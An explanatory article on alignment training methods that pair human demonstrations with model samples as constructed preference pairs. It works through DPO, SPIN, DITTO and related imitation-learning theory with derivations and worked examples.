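# Treating human demonstrations as preferred over model samples in language model alignment

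## What does it mean to treat a demonstration as preferred?

Treating demonstrations as preferred is a family of methods for training language models. A developer starts with examples of good responses, has the model write its own response to each of the same prompts, and trains the model as if a judge had compared each pair and picked the example, although no judge did. These methods are used in alignment, the stage of training that follows pre-training on large amounts of text and aims to make a model's responses match what people want.

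Alignment usually uses two kinds of human data. A demonstration is a response that a person wrote or edited to show what the model should produce for a prompt. A comparison is a judgement about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparisons are often easier to collect. Judging two answers takes less skill and time than writing a good one. But many people have demonstrations and no comparisons, such as a firm with an archive of good replies to customers or anyone with a folder of sent mail. Pairing each demonstration with a model sample lets them use training methods that would otherwise need comparisons.

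### Training on demonstrations

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before the $j$-th. A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. A *model sample* is a response drawn from the current policy or an earlier version of it.

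The plainest use of demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator, whom the formula treats as one more policy. In words: make each token of the demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that this has the same solutions as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between demonstrator and model, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A perfect result would therefore be a model that writes exactly as the demonstrator does. Nothing in the loss refers to what the model would have written instead.

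### Training on comparisons

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "wins") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loses"). In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the same fine-tuned model, and human labellers pick the one they prefer.

Turning those choices into a training signal takes some theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability of a choice to

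$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The larger the gap in reward, the more reliably people pick the better response. With no gap, they are equally likely to pick either one. With a gap of 1, they pick the better one 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time.

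Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this in two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, so that its scores make the collected choices likely. The developer then trains the policy to score well without drifting far from where it began. This second step is *KL-regularised reward maximisation*:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

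The objective is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed model that is usually the result of SFT. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the maximisation above has an exact solution:

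$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

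$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. What remains is the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

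In words: a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

The objective is to widen the gap $\Delta_\theta$ in implicit reward between the chosen response and the rejected one across all the preference pairs. When training starts from the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero, so the gap is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training then makes the chosen response twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the gap rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

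Each step of gradient descent raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w))$. The weight is large when the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is higher for $y_l$ than for $y_w$, and small once the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model degenerate.

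### Building a pair from one email

Consider the prompt "Write an email to your advisor asking for feedback", one of the example tasks in a user study by Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Suppose a doctoral student has already sent such an email:

> Hi Ana, chapter 2 is attached. Section 3 is the part I trust least. Could you look at that before Thursday?

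The developer gives the same prompt to the model and draws a sample:

> Dear Professor Silva, I would be grateful for your feedback on my chapter as soon as is convenient.

Both texts are invented, but the second opens with a stock phrase that GPT-4 does use. Shaikh and colleagues list "hope this message finds you well" among the phrases that distinguish GPT-4's emails from those of a model trained on the participants' own writing. The developer stores the prompt with the student's email as $y_w$ and the sample as $y_l$. The DPO loss can be computed on this triple as on any other. Each additional sample gives another pair from the same email, without limit, which is much of the appeal when demonstrations are few.

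This is a *constructed pair*, labeled according to the source of each response, whereas in a collected comparison somebody has read both. Zeng and colleagues give an example of ordinary preference data in which the question is how to answer a professor about a late assignment. One response offers a polite apology and an explanation, and the other says "Just say you were busy". Almost any reader would label that pair the same way. The two emails to Ana are harder to label, because the student would presumably pick the first but a panel of strangers might well split.

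Whether a demonstration should be labeled as preferred depends on whose preferences the reward represents. Shaikh and colleagues define $r$ as the objective of one individual, so an email that person wrote is plausibly preferred to a model's sample. If $r$ represents the average taste of many users, as in most RLHF, labeling the email as preferred needs a separate argument.

### What the label assumes

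Zeng and colleagues remark that when a developer learns a reward from demonstrations alone, the demonstration is "always treated as the preferred data", and they call this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. Shaikh and colleagues give the assumption an exact form. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

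The formula means that the demonstrator's responses have, on average, at least as high a reward as those of any model. This is true by definition here, because the "expert policy" is defined as the one that maximises expected reward. For a real person, it is an empirical claim that can be false. Training requires a little less, because the demonstrator only has to match or beat the policies that supply the rejected responses. But if those include later and better versions of the model, the claim has to hold for them too.

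The inequality compares two averages over prompts and responses, while the label applies to one pair. A demonstrator can be better overall but worse on a particular kind of prompt, or usually better on a prompt but occasionally write a worse response to it. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons derive "from policies instead of individual examples". Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) drew the same distinction in earlier work on simulated robots, *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*. They define "expert over agent" as a ranking of two whole patterns of behaviour by expected reward, and add that even unlimited expert data cannot rank all individual trajectories (recorded runs of behaviour).

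How often would the label be wrong for a demonstrator who really is better? Let the rewards of demonstrations follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and those of model samples a normal distribution with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. Draw one of each, independently. The difference, demonstration minus sample, is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt 2$. The sample is better whenever that difference falls below zero:

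$$P(\text{sample better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 1}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi(-0.707) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A full standard deviation is a comfortable lead, and still the model sample wins about 24% of pairs. Among 1,000 constructed pairs, some 240 would train the model against the better response.

Statisticians call the complementary figure, 76%, the common language effect size. It is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of another. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, it equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt 2)$, where $d$ is the gap between the means in standard deviations.

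| Demonstrator's lead ($d$) | Demonstration better | Model sample better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |

These figures assume normal distributions. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated skewed groups and groups with unequal spread, and found that the common language effect size could be badly biased. With enough skew, the group with the higher average can even be worse in most pairs. Suppose one demonstration in ten has a reward of 20, the other nine have a reward of 0, and every model sample has a reward of 1. The demonstrations average 2, twice the model's average, but the model sample is better in 90% of pairs.

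Collected comparisons also contain wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry model allows for them, mostly where the two responses are close. Constructed pairs are mislabelled whenever the model sample is better, however large the gap. In the normal example, the sample is better by more than one standard deviation in about 8% of pairs. A Bradley-Terry rater working on the same reward scale would mislabel such a pair at most 27% of the time. The DPO weight may make these errors more harmful. If the implicit reward comes to favour a sample that really is better, the weight on that pair grows, and the loss pushes harder in the wrong direction. These errors don't make the method hopeless, since three in four labels in the normal example are right, but they do mean that the size of the demonstrator's lead matters as well as its sign.

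Labelling by origin is older than its use on language models. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a policy to copy a demonstrator on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, then ran it with increasing amounts of random noise. They labelled each run as better than any run with more noise, without using human rankings. This method assumes only that the demonstrator beats random behaviour and that more noise makes play worse. Those assumptions are much safer than the one in the email example, where the rejected response comes from a fluent model whose output has not been deliberately degraded.

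### Where the chosen responses come from

It matters who or what wrote the chosen responses. Some developers have thousands of demonstrations from many people, the kind of dataset normally used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, pairs such a dataset with samples from the model's previous iteration. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) describes the same pairing of an "annotated" response with a synthetic one. Chen and colleagues refer to human data throughout, but the dialogues in their main experiment came from UltraChat, a corpus generated with OpenAI's models.

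At the other extreme, DITTO (Shaikh et al.) works with fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. The assumption that demonstrations are preferred then concerns only that person's taste, on which they are the best authority.

The chosen responses may also come from a stronger model. In Zeng and colleagues' definition of a demonstration, the expert is typically human but sometimes a large, well-aligned model such as GPT-4. Training a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) describes using the student's own failures as the rejected responses as a common default when distillation uses preference pairs. This assumes that the teacher is more capable than the student, which developers can measure. For code or mathematics, they can often check the individual answers too, so that the label doesn't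 depend only on which model wrote the response.

Adding a supervised loss to a preference loss is a separate practice, though the two often appear together. Its usual form is a *joint objective*:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is a preference loss such as DPO's and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the supervised term. In words: learn from the pairs and imitate the demonstrations in the same training run. The pairs can be comparisons that people actually made, in which case nobody has to assume that a demonstration beats a model sample. The two terms also act on different quantities. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, while the supervised term acts directly on the demonstration's own probability.

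A developer can construct preference pairs from demonstrations without using a joint objective, and vice versa. DITTO runs a short stage of SFT and then trains on constructed pairs with DPO alone, so it has no joint objective. Zeng and colleagues learn one reward and one policy from demonstrations and collected comparisons in a single stage. Sikchi and colleagues had combined the two sources earlier for simulated robots, with a ranking loss that includes expert over agent as one of several rankings and also accepts human preferences between imperfect runs.

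## Why train against the model's own samples when it can simply imitate the demonstrations?

With unlimited demonstrations, perfect optimisation and a model able to represent any distribution, SFT would already match the demonstrator, and training against model samples could bring the model no closer. The argument for using samples is that real training falls short of this ideal. A model may have too little capacity or too few demonstrations, the optimiser may stop at a poor solution, and small errors may build up as the model writes.

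*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises the objection that sampling from a model gives a developer no new information about the demonstrator. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory under which no computation on a dataset can add information about its source. The samples do show which mistakes the model makes now, and that can matter when training cannot correct all of them.

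### Comparing the gradients

Shaikh and colleagues say that training on constructed pairs raises the probability of the demonstrations and lowers that of the model's current samples, while standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only does the former. This is a little too simple, because probabilities sum to one, so SFT must also lower the probability of some other outputs.

Suppose the model can give only three responses to the email prompt: the student's email (probability 0.1), the stock email (0.6) and a third email (0.3). The model assigns each response a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One SFT step on the student's email moves the three scores in the direction $(+0.9, -0.6, -0.3)$. So SFT already lowers the scores of the other responses, and it lowers the most likely one the most.

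A constructed pair raises the score of the student's email by one unit and lowers the score of whichever response the model happened to sample. If the sample is the student's email itself, the two changes cancel. The average over samples is

$$0.6\,(1,-1,0) + 0.3\,(1,0,-1) + 0.1\,(0,0,0) = (0.9,\,-0.6,\,-0.3)$$

which is the SFT step again. Swamy and colleagues prove this in general for a "linear" variant of SPIN, whose loss uses the gap $\Delta_\theta$ directly instead of $\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. The term for the rejected samples vanishes on average:

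$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

If the reference policy, the starting policy and the source of the samples are all the same model, the expected first step on the DPO loss is the SFT step multiplied by $\beta/2$, because every pair starts with a gap of zero and a weight of one half.

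The methods differ after that, because developers usually draw a batch of samples and train on it for many steps. The samples then come from an old policy $\pi_t$, and the average above is no longer zero. In the three-response example, SFT pushes the scores in the direction $\pi_E - \pi_\theta$, which shrinks to zero as the model approaches the demonstrator. The linear pair loss keeps pushing the model even after it passes the demonstrator, because its direction, $\pi_E - \pi_t$, never changes.

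DPO prevents this because its weight on a pair shrinks once the pair is in the right order. With unlimited capacity and $\beta = 1$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on these pairs matches the demonstrator, which is also the target of SFT. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN's repeated rounds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the minimizing policy is instead proportional to $\pi_t\,(\pi_E/\pi_t)^{10}$, which exaggerates the differences between the demonstrations and the samples.

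### When the model is too simple to fit the data

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters once a perfect fit is out of reach:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y \pi_E(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x)}$$

SFT minimises forward KL, which averages over what the demonstrator writes and becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does. This leads to *mode covering*, in which the model spreads its probability across every kind of response in the data. Reverse KL averages over what the model writes, and becomes large if the model produces things the demonstrator almost never would. Minimising it leads to *mode seeking*, in which the model concentrates on some kinds of response and drops the rest.

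Take a demonstrator who writes half of her emails casually and half formally, and who mixes the styles only 2% of the time. Let the model be too simple to capture this: it chooses an opening and a closing independently, so the closing cannot depend on the opening. These are the best fits it can manage:

| Email | Demonstrator | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual opening, casual closing | 49% | 25% | 95.3% |
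| Formal opening, formal closing | 49% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Casual opening, formal closing | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Formal opening, casual closing | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |

The forward fit gets the overall share of casual openings and closings exactly right, but half of its emails mix a casual opening with a formal closing or the reverse. The reverse fit mixes styles in under 5% of emails but almost never writes a formal one. A fit that is nearly always formal does equally well. A transformer would easily learn to match a closing to an opening, but it faces the same kind of choice wherever it lacks the capacity or knowledge to match the demonstrations.

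Which error is worse depends on how the model will be used. Zeng and colleagues suggest that mode seeking can be preferable when a developer wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. Mode seeking would be worse for someone who wants a range of drafts to choose from.

Reverse KL is an average over the model's own samples, so training uses those samples to estimate it. The estimate also requires the demonstrator's probability for each sample, which is unknown. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish demonstrations from samples. An ideal discriminator gives a response the probability $D = \pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi_\theta)$ of being a demonstration, so $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ equals $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$, the log-ratio that reverse KL requires.

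Using samples does not by itself make a method mode-seeking. For example, the expected gradient of linear SPIN with fresh samples is the gradient of forward KL. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes linear SPIN as minimising total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). That result comes from optimising over all rewards below a fixed bound, which the paper notes SPIN does not enforce. Neither result covers many steps of training on stored samples with an unbounded reward.

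### Human prefixes and the model's own

SFT trains the model to predict each token given the demonstrator's previous tokens, but when the model generates, it has only its own previous tokens. Text-generation researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and robotics researchers call the result compounding error. If a model has a 1% chance at each token of straying into text unlike any demonstration, the chance that it has strayed at least once in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Once it has strayed, it has to continue from text that SFT never trained it to continue.

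Training on constructed pairs can make the model's bad prefixes rarer, but it would not teach the model to recover from them. Each pair includes the model's own prefixes but labels the whole sample as rejected, without indicating which token went wrong or what should have followed. The usual argument for practising on one's own mistakes is that the learner finds out how to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to a language model, because it cannot take back a token, though it could write a correction if it had learned to.

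Theory also gives some reason to think the problem is smaller than the 87% suggests. Zeng and colleagues report a recent proof that a policy that exactly minimises the SFT loss has guarantees that do not weaken as responses get longer. But exact minimisation is impossible for neural networks, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a preference loss

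The practice of setting a learner's behaviour against an expert's comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then looks for a policy that does well on it. The inference is ambiguous, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by choosing the least committed distribution over behaviours that matches the demonstrations on average. Their data were about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Each route $\zeta$ has a vector of features $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the model gives it a probability proportional to $e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

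$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

where $\tilde f$ is the drivers' average feature vector. In words: make the features of the drivers' routes more rewarding and those of the model's own expected routes less so. On held-out trips, the model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route.

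This looks just like a constructed pair, but the negative term serves a different purpose here. The taxi model assigns raw scores to whole routes, and the negative term comes from the normalising sum that turns those scores into probabilities. Without it, training could raise every score at once. This reason for negatives does not apply to language models, which normalise at every token, so their probabilities sum to one automatically. That is also why the corresponding term averages to zero in Swamy and colleagues' theorem.

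Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), replaced the fixed list of features with a neural network. They first showed that learning a reward and then optimising a policy for it amounts to matching the expert's *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. With a finite set of demonstrations, an exact match would be useless, because it would forbid every action the expert did not happen to take in the recorded data. GAIL relaxes the match by pitting a policy against a discriminator:

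$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log D(s, a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s, a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the learner, and $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the policy to make its actions harder to distinguish from the demonstrations. With an ideal discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

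Ho and Ermon tested GAIL, which trains on the learner's own behaviour, on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning (the equivalent of SFT for actions) never passed 60% of expert performance. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The humanoid result is the better argument for training on the learner's own behaviour, but it may not carry over to language models, because a stumbling robot has to handle the physical state it lands in, while in text the next state is just the previous tokens plus one more.

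In their ranking game, Sikchi and colleagues made the step from discriminators to rankings. One player learns a reward that satisfies a set of rankings, and the other learns a policy that maximises the reward. GAIL is the special case in which the only ranking is expert over agent and the reward player makes the gap as large as it can. Their own loss aims for a fixed gap, by regressing the reward of the lower-ranked behaviour towards 0 and that of the higher-ranked towards a number $k$. At equilibrium, the difference in true reward between expert and learner is at most

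$$\frac{4 R^E_{\max}}{1 - \gamma} \sqrt{\frac{(1 - \gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi + 4 R_{\max} \sqrt{\epsilon_r}}{k}}$$

where $R^E_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ cap the true and learned rewards, $\gamma$ discounts future reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy's shortfall from the best possible and $\epsilon_r$ measures the ranking loss's error on new data. If both errors are zero, the learner does as well as the expert. The result assumes that the learned reward can represent the true one.

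DITTO's derivation starts from the same game. Shaikh and colleagues give the reward player the Bradley-Terry loss and the policy player KL-regularised reward maximisation:

$$\min_r\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}^\pi}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big] \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ maximises } r \text{ minus the KL penalty}$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}^\pi$ contains demonstrations ranked above samples from the current policy. Solving this directly would mean running reinforcement learning after every change to the reward. But the policy player's problem has the exact solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. The same substitution works here: putting the implicit reward into the reward player's loss leaves a problem with one player,

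$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^\pi}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is again the gap in implicit reward between the chosen response and the rejected one.

This is the DPO loss, except that the dataset depends on the policy, so the developer has to keep drawing new samples during training. The substitution is exact only if the model can represent the best policy for every reward, which again assumes unlimited capacity.

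Shaikh and colleagues suggest that DITTO might beat SFT because it trains on far more data and because this kind of imitation can sometimes surpass the demonstrator. But pairing seven emails with a hundred samples each makes 700 pairs that contain no more information about the student's taste than the seven emails do. If the extra pairs help, they do so by constraining a model that would otherwise overfit.

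### Precision without model samples

An early result in text generation suggests that negatives are not the only way to get mode-seeking behaviour. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, argued that the SFT loss rewards recall, meaning that the model must be able to produce everything people write, while users care about precision, meaning that what it does produce is good. Their algorithm, GOLD, trains only on demonstrations but weights each token:

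$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t^i \mid x^i, y_{<t}^i)\; \hat Q_t^i\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^i \mid x^i, y_{<t}^i)$$

Dropping the first two factors gives the SFT gradient. The first factor is the model's current probability for the token, so GOLD puts most weight on tokens the model already assigns high probability and little weight on the others. The factor $\hat Q$ estimates the quality of the next few tokens. In the variant GOLD-s, $\hat Q$ is the sum of the probabilities that a model trained with the SFT loss assigns to those tokens.

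Pang and He fine-tuned BART, a pre-trained transformer, with each loss. BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure overlap with a human reference text. The last column comes from crowdworkers, who compared outputs on 200 examples per task.

| Task | Metric | SFT loss | GOLD-s | Preferred GOLD-s / SFT / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | BLEU | 20.68 | 21.98 | 38.0% / 28.5% / 33.5% |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 22.09 | 37.5% / 24.5% / 38.0% |
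| News summaries (XSum) | ROUGE-2 | 22.08 | 22.58 | 35.0% / 21.5% / 43.5% |

The gains are modest, and the margin for question writing, 76 wins to 57, could be due to chance. The gap was larger when the model sampled at random from its 20 most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one. With an older question-writing model, this change lowered BLEU from 14.13 to 10.08 after SFT, but only from 16.06 to 15.38 after GOLD-s. Crowdworkers also rated 736 questions, and quality dropped beyond 14 words for the SFT model but stayed roughly level for GOLD-s.

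GOLD made the models worse on perplexity, the measure that SFT trains them to lower. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to human text, and it rose from 29 to 158 on question writing with the older model. As the email table illustrates, the model writes better by no longer covering part of what people write. Pang and He acknowledge that this trade-off may suit creative writing poorly.

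"Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations" credits GOLD with reducing exposure bias because it trains the model on histories that the model itself produces. But the paper's approximation only reweights the tokens of human texts, so every prefix still comes from a human. A more likely explanation for the steadier quality is that a more precise model strays from human-like text less often.

### What theory leaves to experiment

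Swamy and colleagues tested a similar equivalence on collected comparisons. In theory, learning a reward model and then training on fresh samples should give the same policy as applying DPO directly to the comparisons, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. In their summarisation experiments, however, the method with fresh samples performed better. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a separate reward model is easier to learn. If they are right, a DPO-style loss on constructed pairs would miss much of this benefit, because it has no separate reward model.

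For demonstrations, Li and colleagues provide a direct test. They trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues, using either SFT or three rounds of SPIN, and scored them on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The averages are:

| Model | SFT | SPIN, third round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 73.4 |

With this many demonstrations, training against samples made almost no difference, as the theory predicts for unlimited data. But multiple-choice tests barely measure how a model writes, and the arguments about clashing styles and accumulating errors concern free-form text. The results also depend on plentiful data, whereas DITTO uses fewer than ten demonstrations. With so few, the SFT optimum may be little more than a few memorised emails.

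## How does self-play fine-tuning work, and what did it achieve?

SPIN is the best-known method for training on constructed pairs when demonstrations are plentiful. It needs only a fine-tuned model and the demonstrations used to fine-tune it. Chen and colleagues started from the observation that such a model's answers were still visibly worse than the demonstrations, and that more SFT on the same data did not help.

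### Two players, one model

Each iteration of SPIN is a game between an opponent and a main player. The opponent is the model from the previous iteration, $\pi_t$, which generates a response $y'$ to every prompt in the dataset. The main player is a function $f$ that scores responses. Training fits $f$ so that demonstrations score higher than the opponent's samples:

$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell\big(f(x, y) - f(x, y')\big)\big]$$

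Here $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of available scoring functions and $\ell$ is a convex, decreasing loss. Setting $\ell(z) = -z$ would give the linear variant discussed earlier, whose gradient stays constant however large the gap between scores becomes. Chen and colleagues instead use the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, which flattens out once the gap is large.

The next opponent should maximise the expected score of its responses under $f_{t+1}$, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. (Chen and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$.) This is the RLHF objective with $f_{t+1}$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, so its exact solution has the same form, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f_{t+1}(x, y)/\beta}$.

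So far this needs two networks and two training problems, as GAIL does. SPIN gets down to one by restricting the scoring functions to

$$\mathcal{F}_t = \left\{ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \;:\; \theta \in \Theta \right\}$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of possible parameter settings. Every candidate score is now the implicit reward of some language model. Putting such a score into the exact solution gives $\pi_t \cdot (\pi_\theta / \pi_t) = \pi_\theta$. The language model that defines the best scoring function is therefore also the best next opponent, and a single training run finds both. The loss for that run is

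$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In practice, a developer repeats four steps:

1. Sample one response from $\pi_t$ for each prompt in the dataset.
2. Pair it with the demonstration for that prompt, with the demonstration as the chosen response.
3. Train a copy of the model on the pairs with $L_{\text{SPIN}}$, keeping $\pi_t$ fixed as the reference policy.
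4. Make the trained copy $\pi_{t+1}$, which becomes both the next source of samples and the next reference policy.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues reused the previous iteration's samples alongside the new ones, so every iteration after the first had twice as many pairs as the first. The published algorithm doesn't include this step, but the official code does. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) calls it a "two-step averaging trick" and takes it as the starting point for other ways of regularising SPIN.

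### How SPIN differs from DPO

With the logistic loss, $L_{\text{SPIN}}$ is the DPO loss on constructed pairs. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on NVIDIA's alignment toolkit, calls the two losses identical. Chen and colleagues call the two methods "fundamentally different", and the methods do differ in how they use the loss and what it means.

DPO usually trains once, on a fixed set of comparisons and against a fixed reference policy, whereas SPIN draws new samples and replaces the reference policy at every iteration. SPIN's KL penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each iteration, but no penalty applies to its total distance from the starting model.

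DPO's derivation also assumes that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, while SPIN's makes no assumption about how people choose. SPIN's score represents a degree of belief that a response came from the dataset, so the label on a constructed pair records where each response came from and is always right. The 24% of labels that were wrong in the earlier normal example would therefore count as correct. But this supports a weaker conclusion. If SPIN succeeds, the model resembles the demonstrations, and whether its responses are better depends on whether the demonstrations were. Zeng and colleagues accordingly discuss SPIN alongside SFT, as a way to recover a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

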